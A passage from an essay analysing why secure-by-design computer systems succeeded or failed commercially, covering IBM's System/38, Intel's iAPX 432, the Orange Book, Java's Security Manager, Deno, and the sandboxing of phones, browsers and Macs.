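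IBM's System/38 had two kinds of pointer. An "authorized" pointer contained the right to use an object, as a capability does. It was fast, but the object's owner could not cancel it. An "unauthorized" pointer only identified the object. Each time a program used one, the machine checked the user's profile, which recorded what that user could do. This was slower but let the owner withdraw access. A program could normally use every permission in the profile of the person running it, so the System/38 combined true capabilities with a good deal of ambient authority.

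IBM designed the System/38 for businesses that kept databases and processed transactions. At first it supplied only the business languages COBOL and RPG III, so customers could write applications without learning about capabilities. Compilers translated these applications into an intermediate form, which the system then translated into instructions for the particular machine. This let IBM change the hardware later without making customers rewrite their programs, which was one of its main aims. The designers also wanted strong security, but a customer could value the System/38 without thinking much about security.

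Levy expected the System/38 to become the most widespread machine of its type because it suited commercial work and came from IBM. Its successor, the AS/400, followed in 1988. IBM described the AS/400 as a hardware family under a single operating system and employed more than 2,000 technical and professional staff to program, engineer and manufacture it (IBM, 1988), compared with the dozen or so people who had built Cal.

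The AS/400 sold well, and its descendants now run the IBM i operating system. Silent Signal's *Below MI*, a hacker's guide to IBM i, reports that the system still uses tagged memory and 128-bit pointers, the same size as the System/38's. The machines also still use the translation step. IBM's translator never produces the instructions that set a tag, so protection against forged pointers now depends on software as well as hardware.

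It is harder to establish what the AS/400 dropped. IBM's *AS/400 Security and Auditing Considerations* (1990) emphasizes user profiles and authorization lists, which record who may use each object. The AS/400 still had tags, but this does not prove that it kept authority in its pointers. A tag shows only that a pointer is genuine, and on the System/38 even unauthorized pointers, which carried no rights, had tags. At a minimum, the AS/400 kept the unforgeable pointer, while customers managed access mainly through conventional lists. This is closer to a popular system absorbing part of a secure design than to an outright win for capabilities.

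The line did gain a reputation for security. *V5R4 Security* (Martinson, 2006) reported that some people considered its operating system "bulletproof", but the article appeared in a publication for the system's users and added that no system is completely secure. Buyers also got IBM's backing, a built-in database and programs that would still run after the hardware was replaced. The record does not show how much they valued security compared with these other benefits. The System/38 and AS/400 do show that capability hardware could survive in a commercial product when buyers had other good reasons to choose it.

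### Intel's iAPX 432

Intel had less success with a more ambitious machine. In 1975 it set out to put something much like Hydra, a capability operating system from Carnegie Mellon University, on a few chips. Designing and laying out the chips took more than 100 person-years, according to Levy's *The Intel iAPX 432*. The product appeared in 1981.

Each memory segment on the 432 had separate parts for data and capabilities, and the hardware prevented data instructions from accessing the capabilities. Each procedure call created a new environment containing only the objects that procedure could reach. This came close to least privilege for each procedure, but the machine created a new environment even when related procedures used mostly the same objects. A call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes, and Intel later reduced that to under 100.

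Intel marketed the 432 on productivity rather than protection, aiming it at customers who were spending heavily on large software projects. Intel's *iAPX 432 Object Primer* (1981) describes the fundamental objective as a new architecture that "significantly reduces the cost of software". *Introduction to the iAPX 432 Architecture* (1981) opens by promoting the 432's support for running several processors together and for object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software from self-contained units of data and procedures. Protection helped programmers keep those units apart and catch mistakes.

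By 1983 universities and customers had just over 100 Intel 432 systems, very few for a microprocessor. Levy attributes the failure partly to Intel marketing the machine before the chips and software were ready. Robert Colwell, who studied the 432 as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, later wrote that it had cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why the 432 was slow

In published tests, the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the period, to run small programs. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) investigated why, using Intel's simulator to follow the processor cycle by cycle as it ran these programs.

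Much of the 432's poor performance came from its compiler and its access to memory, and had little to do with checking permissions. The compiler for Ada, the language the 432 was meant to support, did almost nothing to make programs efficient. The code it produced often repeated slow calculations and switched between protected environments unnecessarily. The processor had no registers for data and no data cache, a small fast memory for recently used values, so it had to keep returning to main memory. It sent data and addresses over the same 16 pins, and the standard development system connected it to memory through a slow link. As a result, the processor spent 25% to 40% of its time waiting.

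Colwell, Edward Gehringer and Douglas Jensen published a fuller analysis in 1988, *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432*, and Smotherman summarises their estimates in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*. The three researchers also considered an improved 432 with data registers, wider connections and a cache for capabilities. Even with those changes, they expected its style of object orientation to make it two to three times slower.

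| Cause | Estimated effect | Connection with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak compiler | 25–35% of throughput lost | Indirect, through needless changes of environment |
| Weak instruction set | A further 5–10% lost | None |
| Missing registers, narrow connections and similar limits | No separate figure in the summary | Disputed |
| Object orientation, after the other repairs | 2 to 3 times slower | Direct |

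The first two causes together reduced throughput by 30% to 45%, so removing them would make the machine about 1.4 to 1.8 times faster. If object orientation accounted for another factor of 2 to 3, the combined slowdown would be about 3 to 5.5 times. The 432 was 10 to 20 times slower than the VAX, which leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 7 unexplained. This estimate is crude because the causes overlap and the VAX was a different class of machine, but it suggests that protection alone could not have made the 432 as slow as it was.

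Even so, a factor of two or three is a serious handicap for a new processor. Security accounts for only part of that slowdown, because the 432's hardware also helped to manage processors and running programs as objects. Colwell and colleagues made a narrower comparison that comes closer to measuring the slowdown caused by protection. They calculated that Dhrystone, a standard speed test, would run 20% faster if programs could use an unprotected call where appropriate, which the 432 did not allow.

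All these results come from small programs because the simulator was too unwieldy for large ones, though Intel had designed the machine for large systems. Some of the machine's built-in functions worked well. For instance, it sent messages between running programs much faster than equivalent software did.

In 1995 Colwell wrote, in internet postings that Smotherman reproduces, that the 432 "wasn't slow because it was object-oriented" but because Intel had got some basic things wrong. He also rejected the idea that the long chain of lookups sometimes needed to find an object in memory had crippled it, and said he never saw this ruin performance in his simulations. His finding counts against Edge's explanation that these lookups were mainly to blame.

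In *Revisiting the Intel 432*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2008) draws a different conclusion from the same research. The 1988 paper found performance "dominated, in large part, by artifacts and not by concepts", meaning by the details of this product more than by the ideas behind it. Cantrill argues that the ideas caused many of the bad details. Circuits for managing objects took up space on the chips, and presumably money and attention as well, so Intel left out the caches and registers that a conventional processor would have had. If he is right, protection indirectly caused some of the slowness that the researchers counted as unrelated to it.

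That argument is plausible for the registers and caches. Smith (2015), in *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, agrees that the limited size of chips in the late 1970s forced some of the design choices, though not all of them. The argument is less convincing for the compiler, which Intel could have improved without more room on the chip. Protection also didn't require the designers to assume that programs would need almost no constants in their instructions other than 0 and 1. As manufacturers learned to fit more circuits on a chip, the competition for space would have eased. Protection did make the 432 slower, directly and probably indirectly, but a better-executed version would have been several times faster with its protection intact.

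### Weighing the rival causes

Levy concludes in his closing chapter, *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, that capability computers are probably not inherently slower than conventional ones. He blames many of the early problems on peculiar designs and unsuitable hardware. CAP's hierarchy and Cal's ordinary Control Data machine both support this explanation. The later estimate for an improved 432 is harder to reconcile with his view, at least for a machine that builds a new protected environment at every call.

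Levy himself had warned that slow protected calls could push programmers into a style contrary to the one the designers intended. Plessey and IBM, whose machines found lasting uses, both compromised on protection. Plessey left some registers uncleared, and IBM offered a fast pointer that an owner could not revoke. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a product has a better chance if it doesn't impose the overhead of full protection at every step.

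The System/38 may have succeeded where the 432 failed because it supported familiar languages. IBM's customers could work in COBOL and RPG, while the 432 depended on Ada, a new language, and on a compiler that wasted much of the machine's speed. Complexity does not explain the difference, since Levy ranked both machines among the most complex architectures in existence. Porting cost and lock-in may also have hurt the 432, but it was so slow that we cannot tell from its sales whether customers would have rewritten their programs for a good version. Cal is the clearest evidence against porting cost as a general explanation.

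The evidence on timing is mixed. IBM delivered the System/38 two years after announcing it, and the product survived. Intel spent six years on the 432 and then, in Levy's judgement, started selling it too soon. The evidence of poor management is strong only for Cal, whose builders admitted it. Price may have influenced buyers of all three commercial machines, but there is no way to tell how much without prices for comparable rival machines.

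None of the three companies made security its main selling point. Plessey sold reliability, IBM sold a business system that would outlast its hardware, and Intel sold cheaper software development. Among the systems Levy examined, only the System/38 let an owner take back access, and he suspected that the other designers were less concerned about the security problems that arise when capabilities spread freely. He thought it was an open question whether capabilities could make a system secure, because on most of these machines it was hard to find out who had access to an object. The three companies' sales are therefore better evidence of what protection cost than of what buyers would have paid for security.

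## A secure operating system, Java's Security Manager and Deno

Digital Equipment's VAX security kernel is better evidence of what buyers will pay for security than the capability machines from Plessey, IBM and Intel. Those companies were mainly selling other things, but Digital, a large American computer maker, built the kernel for customers who wanted security above all. The US government was then trying to create a market for such products. Two later cases test other explanations for failure. Java's Security Manager reached nearly everyone who installed Java, so poor distribution cannot explain why so few people used it. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, launched without support for most existing software and later added it.

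### The Orange Book

Around 1970 the US military wanted to keep classified data on shared computers that people without security clearance could also use. In 1972 a panel of experts estimated that the lack of suitable systems was costing $100 million a year. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the government tried to obtain such systems. At first it paid contractors to develop secure operating systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate commercial vendors' products against them. The criteria came out in 1983 as the Orange Book.

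Its more demanding classes required mandatory access control. On an ordinary system, anyone who can read a file can give a copy to someone else. Under mandatory control, every file has a label, such as Secret, and every user has a clearance. If a program has read Secret data, the operating system stops it from writing that data anywhere a person without clearance could read it. The rule holds even if the program is malicious, so mandatory access control counts as secure by design in the sense used here.

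| Class | Main addition at each step | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who can access their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A clearly documented security model | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, using approved software tools, that the design fits the model | 4 |

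The totals add up Lipner's yearly figures, which count new versions of the same product separately. The Orange Book's developers had expected vendors to pass quickly at C2, move on to B1, and then climb higher as customers asked for more. The evaluation centre's staff nicknamed B1 "training wheels". By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above: Multics, which had begun as a research system, and Honeywell's SCOMP. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix for the PC, but gave it to a security consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

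### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital aimed for A1 with a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that divides one computer into several virtual machines (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*). Each virtual machine could run an ordinary operating system, so customers could in principle keep much of their existing software.

The project began in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but full trials with outside users did not start until late 1989. Its builders reported that the trials were highly successful and believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 without putting the kernel on sale.

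By then the computers it ran on were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest models. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet networking, and potential users complained. Many customers were also replacing shared computers with individual workstations. Digital had plans to deal with all these problems but did not believe sales would ever cover the expense. Export rules would probably have blocked many sales abroad, even to close NATO allies.

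Some of those involved thought there were enough potential customers. Lipner, the manager responsible, disagreed and cancelled the project, so he had an interest in showing that the market was too small. But Honeywell's experience supports him, since it sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even. When Honeywell later considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would make the market at most 5% larger than a B3 rating would.

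### Why a government mandate did not create a market

The government did create a market for the level of security it required. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors completed only three or four evaluations a year across all levels between 1988 and 1991, but they completed 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and government buyers soon found it hard to buy one that had not passed.

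No comparable rule required A1. Agencies often asked for strong security when they invited bids, then waived or weakened the requirement. Highly secure systems took so long to develop and evaluate that they were expensive and out of date by the time they went on sale, so agencies had good reason to choose something else. Low sales then raised the cost of each copy.

Lipner concludes that the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. The plan depended on businesses wanting mandatory controls too, and by 1990 it was clear that they did not. Banks, for example, worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them. Even for military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found in an experiment that a system following the formal security model was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems practical by exempting trusted programs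 from the rules, but this weakened the guarantee that had justified the rules.

Vendors also could not be sure what rating their work would earn. An early draft of the Orange Book gave IBM's RACF, an add-on security product, as an example of C2, but RACF received only C1. People at the time put this down to its failure to clear old data from reused storage. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the system too much. The evaluators made another vendor, whose access control resembled capabilities, build a tool to report who could access what, which had also been hard to find out on most early capability machines. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, notes that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers, although customers were increasingly connecting theirs to networks.

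Externalities within the government may have made matters worse. An office that bought an A1 system would pay for it from its own budget and put up with its inconvenience, while a leak could harm the whole government. That could explain why agencies asked for strong security and then dropped the requirement. But they could also reasonably keep classified work on separate computers in locked rooms, as they had before. Cheaper computers probably made this more attractive.

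### How Java's Security Manager worked

The Security Manager, part of Java from its first release in the 1990s, enforced the sandbox around applets in web pages. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a proposal to phase out the Security Manager, explains that in the first version, code already on the user's computer could do anything, while code from the internet could not touch files or the network. Java's standard libraries were small enough for their developers to put a check in front of every sensitive operation.

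This rule soon became inadequate because developers wanted some applets to have more access, and the libraries gained powerful functions, such as connecting to databases, that not every local program needed. In version 1.2, Java's developers redesigned the Security Manager around least privilege. All code started without access, and users could grant specific permissions to particular pieces of code.

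When a program tried to open a file, the library method for opening files first called the Security Manager, which checked all the code in the chain of calls leading to the request. It normally allowed the operation only if every piece had permission. Code without access to a file therefore could not open it by calling a more trusted library.

This rule would have stopped the accident at Tymshare, where a customer got a compiler to overwrite the billing records. Suppose the compiler had been a Java library called by the customer's own program. The compiler had permission to write to the billing file but the customer's program did not, so the Security Manager would have blocked the write. It would also have stopped the compiler from saving its usage statistics, because the customer's program had no right to write to the statistics file either. To allow this, the compiler's author would have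 had to mark the operation that saved the statistics as relying on the compiler's own permission, so that the check ignored its callers.

Java's libraries needed many such exceptions. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486*, the later proposal to disable the Security Manager permanently, gives the example of a program that has no permission to read files but requests the local time. Java's time library has to use its own permission to read the time-zone database. More than 1,000 methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. The maintainers reviewed every change to these methods with great care and had to design every new feature with the Security Manager in mind.

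### Why so few people turned it on

A developer who turned on the Security Manager had to list permissions for everything the program did, because the rules offered no way to allow everything with a few exceptions. Someone who only wanted to limit which folder a program could read also had to work out what permissions it needed for other operations, such as writing files and opening network connections.

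Libraries made the list of permissions harder to write. If a library needed a permission, the application calling it usually needed the same one, unless the library's author had marked the operation as an exception. Few developers documented the permissions their libraries needed. It was easiest to grant every permission, and Mullan and Buckley report that most of the few applications that used the Security Manager did so.

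The checks also slowed programs down, often unacceptably, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line. Library authors then had less reason to support it, which made it harder for application developers to turn on. This was a network effect within Java. Almost every user had the Security Manager, but using it was practical only if other developers had prepared their code for it.

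As Java changed, the Security Manager also protected against fewer of the threats that mattered. In 2018, Oracle, which leads Java's development, removed the browser plug-in for applets from its version of Java. On servers, a common danger was malicious data sent to a legitimate program. According to Mullan, the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list.

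Java 17 began warning users in 2021 that the Security Manager would be removed. The maintainers saw hardly any discussion of the warnings, and several of the few projects that supported the Security Manager, including the web server Tomcat, dropped their support. In Java 24, released in March 2025, a program that tries to turn it on at launch fails to start and reports an error. OpenJDK's *Deprecate security permission classes for removal* marks leftover permission classes in Java 25 for later removal.

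Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted to stop maintaining the feature, and Oracle (2024) lists the burden on contributors among its reasons for removal. Neither proposal includes a count of the applications that used it. The lack of complaints is informative because users could not suppress the warnings, but companies that stayed on older versions of Java would never have seen them. The best evidence that demand was low is probably that other projects decided to drop support.

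The campaign site *Discuss JEP 411* objected that most applications do not need everything Java lets them do, such as compiling new code while they run, and that each unnecessary function helps attackers. Firmstone, in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, also defended least privilege. In an exchange included in Buckley's *JEP proposed to target JDK 24* (2024), the developer Loïc Mathieu suggested something simpler, a short wrapper for running a plug-in that would prevent it from starting other programs, shutting down the application or opening files outside one folder. A single request is little evidence of demand, but it suggests that some developers disliked the Security Manager's complexity more than the idea of restriction.

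The maintainers now recommend restricting the whole Java program from outside, with containers or the operating system's sandbox. A container gives a program a limited view of the computer it runs on. Mullan and Buckley say that these tools are widely used and relatively easy to learn. The tools are less precise than the Security Manager, because a container applies the same limits to an application and to any plug-in running inside it. But many Java developers accepted them after rejecting the Security Manager, which, unlike these tools, required changes throughout their code.

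### Deno's launch without Node

Deno is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, mostly on servers. Ryan Dahl, who had earlier created the dominant runtime, Node.js, announced it in 2018. By default, a Node program can read any file its user can and connect to any network address, while a Deno program starts with no access to files or the network. The person starting a Deno program can specify exactly which files and folders it may read or change and which network hosts it may contact (Willison, 2026, *Deno is joining Cloudflare*). The same permissions cover the whole program, including its libraries, so Deno avoided the most complicated part of Java's design.

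Deno's developers initially focused on web standards instead of compatibility with Node. Kelly (2026), an early contributor who became the company's third employee, describes those years in *The Demise of Deno*. Deno needed its own supporting software, and Kelly wrote a web server framework because nothing suitable existed. People inside and outside the company pressed for a way to use the enormous stock of software written for Node. Kelly opposed this, fearing that it would drain resources and stop Deno from moving forward, but Dahl argued that the company's survival depended on it.

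Dahl's side won, and Deno 2, released in October 2024, could run much of the existing Node software. About six months later, the company, also called Deno, reported that its monthly users had more than doubled and said compatibility had removed "a major adoption barrier". It gave no user count, and it was replying to critics who thought the product was in decline. If the claim is right, it is good evidence that having to replace or rewrite software had kept people away from Deno.

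Those extra users were not enough. The company had cut its hosting service for Deno programs from 35 regions to 6, partly because of cost. Many employees left in March 2026. Kelly, who had left a few years earlier, suspected that the company was running out of money but did not know the details. On 9 October 2026, Deno announced that its whole team was joining Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The team will release fixes for the runtime for another year and then stop developing it, but the code is open source, so others can continue. The hosting service will close after six months.

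### Why Deno stopped

Dahl explained the decision in an online comment that Willison quotes. Compatibility had forced Deno to behave exactly as Node did, and there was little point in rebuilding something that already worked. "Marginal performance or UX [user experience] or security benefits are not enough," Dahl wrote. Deno needed compatibility because developers otherwise had to give up too much software to use it, but compatibility also gave them less reason to leave Node.

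Deno still had its permission system after adding compatibility, but Dahl argued that the system did not offer enough of an improvement to justify a separate runtime. By then he was more interested in a new system for building servers, which would naturally make Deno seem less important. Kelly adds that Dahl likes to build better tools but tends not to stay with them for long.

Kelly also thinks that competition from Deno and another new runtime, Bun, pushed Node's developers to improve it until there was little reason to use either alternative. Bun was promoted more for speed than for restriction, and it too lost its independence when Anthropic bought it. This suggests that Deno would have struggled against Node even without a permission system. AI coding agents may have weakened Deno's appeal further. Kelly argues that its convenient built-in tools matter less when an agent can assemble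 or write its own.

Deno also offered more than security. The company's 2025 post listed eleven built-in features, including permissions, automatic code formatting and support for TypeScript, a popular extension of JavaScript. We therefore cannot infer from the product's failure how many developers would have switched for the permissions alone.

Node now has its own permission system. Its developers added an experimental version in April 2023 and declared it stable in January 2025, more than a year before Deno gave up. Willison reports that, as of October 2026, it could turn all network access on or off but could not allow particular hosts. A program that needs to contact one service must therefore have permission to contact any server on the internet, including an attacker's.

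Whether this is a partial success for Deno depends on how much Deno influenced Node's permission system and how many developers use that system, and both are uncertain. Kelly's account of competition suggests that Deno may have influenced Node's developers, but Kelly does not discuss permissions specifically. Developers also have to turn Node's system on for each program, and if few do, it could fail as Java's Security Manager did. Still, the possible benefit is large because Node has so many users, and they can try restriction without moving to another runtime.

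### Who would have paid and who would have gained

| System | Who bore the cost | Who would have gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX security kernel | Digital, and any agency that bought it | The government as a whole | Never went on sale |
| Java's Security Manager | Java's maintainers and other developers | Companies running Java programs, and their customers | Shipped, seldom used, then disabled |
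| Deno | Its backers, and developers leaving Node | Developers and companies running its programs | Discontinued; Node has a weaker version |

Externalities fit the VAX kernel best, since the office paying for security would have received only part of the benefit. They explain Java's Security Manager and Deno less well, because a company that restricted its programs would have protected its own files and servers, and economic theory predicts that buyers will pay for that. Most companies still did not think it was worth the trouble. They may have underestimated the danger, or correctly judged that the extra protection was worth less than the work.

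The theory also predicts that secure systems that run existing software will last longer than those that require it to be rewritten. The VAX kernel supported existing software but never reached the market, and Deno was actively developed for only two more years after it became compatible. Compatibility was not enough in either case, although Deno's growth after 2024 suggests that it helped. Java shows a gap in the prediction, because old programs ran well on a version that included the Security Manager as long as nobody turned it on. The relevant measure is how much work it takes to run a program with the restrictions active.

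The cases give more support to Anderson's argument that platforms suffer when they make work for developers. The Security Manager made work for developers throughout Java, and they avoided using it. Node's history also matches the prediction that a platform adds protection after it becomes dominant. Java instead started with strict limits on applets and relaxed them as developers wanted to do more, which fits the prediction that fixed limits work best when a product has a narrow set of uses.

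In all three cases, buyers or developers could choose a less restricted alternative and stay in the same market. Agencies could buy ordinary operating systems, Java developers could leave the Security Manager off, and JavaScript developers could stay with Node. These cases therefore don't show what happens when developers must accept a restriction to reach their customers, as they must with the sandboxes on phones.

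## Restricted systems that won their markets

Smartphones are the largest exception to the pattern of secure designs losing. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 2.5 billion Android devices in monthly use. Android and the iPhone both run every app that users install in a sandbox. Browsers and cloud data centres also confine code, mostly without their users noticing. Apple and Microsoft have each sold restricted and unrestricted systems side by side, which helps show why some restrictions last.

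### How phones confine apps

Android's designers avoided the ambient authority of desktop programs by adapting an old Unix feature. Unix separates the users of a shared computer by giving each one a number and checking that number when a program tries to open a file. Android gives each app its own number and folder, so the kernel separates a game from a banking app as it would separate two users. Even a malicious app cannot open the files that other apps keep in their own folders.

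Android's security boundary surrounds the whole app. Mayrhofer and colleagues, who worked on Android at Google, write that, unlike Java's security model, Android deliberately does not rely on separating code inside a running program. Developers can therefore use almost any programming language and do not have to work out permissions for each library. But an advertising library inside an app gets every permission the app has.

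In early versions of Android, an app could expose its own files by mistake, and system programs running with the administrator's authority faced almost no limits. Version 5 extended SELinux, a further set of rules that apps cannot override, to all programs running outside the kernel.

Apps also need things outside their folders, such as the camera or the user's location. At first, Android users approved an app's whole list of permissions when they installed it. Google concluded that users were poorly equipped to decide then, and from Android 6 an app had to ask for sensitive permissions when it first needed them. Android 10 let users share their location only while using the app, and Android 11 let them grant a permission for a single occasion. Because people stop reading questions that come too often, Android grants low-risk permissions automatically and asks about related ones together.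 Android doesn't need to ask when an app uses the contacts picker, because the user chooses one person and the app receives only that entry, much as the capability version of Word received only the document its user had clicked.

Google could impose these rules partly because Android had no older apps to keep running. It also had power over phone makers, who can't advertise a phone as Android until it passes compatibility tests, including tests of the security rules. Google has kept tightening the rules, typically with a warning in one release and enforcement in the next. Its Play store requires new apps and updates to be designed for a recent version of Android.

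Apple was in a similar position when it opened the iPhone to outside developers in 2008. The phone's operating system, iOS, runs each app in its own container, and the kernel shuts down any app that lacks one. Steve Jobs said Apple wanted to combine the dependability of an iPod, which ran no outside software, with a PC's ability to run other companies' programs. The remark appears in the *Epic v. Apple order* of September 2021, in which a US federal court ruled on a complaint by the games company Epic about Apple's control of app sales. The judge also cited Apple's internal surveys, in which 50% to 62% of iPhone users in most countries said security and privacy were an important part of their decision to buy. Users could say this without spending any money, so the figures don't show what they would have paid for security and privacy.

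The judge found that Apple's control subjected developers to delays and mistaken rejections but also helped them, especially small and unknown ones, because users who trusted the store downloaded apps freely. Anderson's theory is that a vendor competing for dominance will restrict developers lightly. Apple was strict with iPhone developers from the start and won anyway, but users' trust gave those developers something valuable in return. Android is harder to reconcile with the theory, because Google put apps in a sandbox while it was still trying to win the market. Android's later tightening is what Anderson would expect.

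### Browsers and cloud computers

A web browser constantly runs code from strangers. In older browsers, an attacker who found a bug in the part that interprets web pages could often do anything the user could. Google's Chrome, launched in 2008, runs that part in separate processes with very little authority, which must go through a more trusted process for anything they need from the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over one of these processes needs a second bug to get out. Mayrhofer and colleagues report that on Android, such a process has no permissions and can contact only two system services.

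This still left pages from different websites sharing a process, so a malicious page that escaped the browser's own checks might read another site's data from memory. In 2018, after researchers showed that flaws in processors made such theft easier, Google turned on site isolation for Chrome's desktop users, which gives each website its own process but uses roughly a tenth more memory. Websites mostly needed no changes, and users did not have to decide anything because Chrome updates itself.

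Like Tymshare, cloud companies rent computers to many customers at once, and they use virtual machines to keep those customers apart. Software called a hypervisor controls each virtual machine's access to the real memory and disks, much as Digital's cancelled VAX kernel did. A cloud company needs this separation to rent one machine to customers who distrust each other, whereas Digital had to find buyers who wanted it for its own sake. Customers can bring their existing operating systems and programs. If one customer could read another's data, the cloud company could lose much of its business, so it bears more of the loss from a weak boundary than most software vendors do.

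The cloud companies built this market without the formal proof that an A1 rating required. Customers can see that they have a separate machine, but few can judge how hard it would be to break out of it. They buy the separation without the proof, which fits the prediction that restrictions sell better when customers can see them working.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It protects against memory errors such as buffer overflows and use-after-free errors. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of one piece of memory and alters the next. In a use-after-free error, a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may now hold something else.

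Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains how secret tags catch both errors. The system attaches a tag to each piece of memory it hands out, and the hardware allows access only if the request carries the same tag. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so an overflow into the next piece fails the check. The system also changes the tag when it reuses memory, so requests carrying the old tag fail too. These checks limit what an attacker can do with a bug inside a program, but not which files or devices the program may use.

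Arm, which designs the processor architecture Apple uses, published a version of memory tagging in 2019. One of its modes reported errors only after a delay, which gave attackers time to act. Apple insisted on immediate checks and worked with Arm on a stronger specification, released in 2022. Apple also designed its chips and operating system together, in an effort that took about five years. To limit the slowdown, software keeps different types of data apart in memory, and hardware tags protect the areas too small to separate this way. Apple reports minimal effect on performance. It contrasts its always-on protection with Google's, which was then available to Android users who joined a programme for people at high risk.

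Apple's researchers tried to adapt real attacks to the new system and could not get any of them to work again, though the company was testing its own product. Some errors remain possible, such as an overflow that stays within a single tagged piece of memory. The protection is mainly aimed at expensive spyware that targets very few people, so most buyers would have little reason to pay extra for it, but it comes with the phone, so they don't have to decide whether to buy it.

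Apple could also do most of the work itself, because it designed the chip and controlled the kernel and the more than 70 other system processes that the protection covers. Even with this much control, Apple left the protection optional for outside developers' apps, where requiring it would have made work for those developers.

### What Mac developers did when they had a choice

The Mac is the closest thing to a control group for the iPhone. Apple makes both, and iOS grew out of the Mac's operating system and shares its kernel. Apple added sandboxing to the Mac in 2007 and a simpler version for outside developers, the App Sandbox, in 2011. In June 2012 it required new apps in the Mac App Store to use the App Sandbox, but developers could still sell unrestricted programs elsewhere.

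For *State of the Sandbox* (2019), Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues downloaded all the free apps they could find in the Mac App Store and thousands more from MacUpdate, an independent download site. They started each app, waited about 30 seconds, and checked through the operating system whether it was in a sandbox. For *R+R*, Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the study about five years later and added open-source programs.

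| Source of the apps | Share using the App Sandbox, 2018 | Share using it, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 93.5% of 8,366 | 99.1% of 4,314 |
| MacUpdate | 10.9% of 4,672 | 26.1% of 564 |
| Open-source collections | Not studied | 17.8% of 1,757 |

Almost all the exceptions in the store in 2018 predated the rule. The difference between the store and MacUpdate could partly reflect which developers chose each outlet, since some programs cannot work inside the sandbox. iMore's *The Mac App Store and the trouble with sandboxing* gives as examples many apps that use plug-ins and some that record audio or the screen. But Blochberger and colleagues found 173 apps in both places. Of these, 147 used the sandbox in the store version, and 94 of those, nearly two-thirds, did not use it in the MacUpdate version. The developers of these 94 apps had evidently made a version that worked in the sandbox,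 though some of their MacUpdate versions may have been out of date or had features that the sandbox would have blocked.

The later study found fewer apps in both places, but the pattern was similar. Of 26 apps whose store version used the sandbox, 14 had an unsandboxed version on MacUpdate. The rise in MacUpdate's overall share suggests that voluntary use grew, although the researchers got usable results for only about a quarter of the MacUpdate apps they had selected. Both studies also miss some restricted programs. *Sandboxing on macOS* explains that many large applications sold outside the store write their own sandbox rules because Apple's are too inflexible.

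Blochberger and colleagues conclude that Apple's enforcement is the main reason Mac apps use the App Sandbox, and the paired versions support that conclusion. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified in the Epic case that Mac users already expected to download programs freely from the internet, which limited what Apple could enforce. This explanation is plausible, though Apple had an interest in distinguishing the Mac from the iPhone.

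The case provides much weaker evidence about how much harm the iPhone's rules prevent. Federighi also testified that iOS had set a much higher bar for protecting customers and that "the Mac is not meeting that bar today" (MacRumors, *Apple's Craig Federighi*, 2021). The judge gave this testimony little weight because Apple collected malware data only on the Mac and had previously described the Mac as safe.

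### Windows RT and S mode

Microsoft tried to bring phone-style restrictions to Windows. In *Building Windows for the ARM processor architecture*, Sinofsky (2012), who ran its Windows division, described a version, later called Windows RT, for tablets and light laptops with Arm processors. It would not run existing desktop programs, Microsoft would not let developers port them, and customers could get new apps only from Microsoft's store. Sinofsky argued that old programs would drain the battery, make the machine less reliable and let in existing viruses. Microsoft exempted desktop versions of its own Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote, which it had reworked for the new machines.

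To use their in-house programs with Windows RT, businesses would have to rebuild or replace them, or run them remotely on another computer, according to Directions on Microsoft (2012). In July 2013 Microsoft cut the price of its Windows RT tablet, the Surface RT, by $150 to $349 and recorded a $900 million charge, according to ITPro's *Surface RT $900m write down hits Microsoft's Q4 hard*. Forrester's *With Windows RT Struggling, Microsoft Should Bring Office To iPad* blamed the system's troubles on a shortage of apps that dated from its launch, and noted that Samsung had left the market within three months. Microsoft had stopped making Windows RT devices by early 2015.

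Apple's iPad was as restrictive as Windows RT, yet it was the product Microsoft was trying to catch, so customers were not simply refusing to buy locked-down tablets. The iPad already had plenty of apps, and nobody expected it to run Windows programs. Windows RT looked like Windows and was sold alongside PCs that could run those programs. Because it also arrived late, its failure does not show how much of the problem was restriction and how much was Apple's lead.

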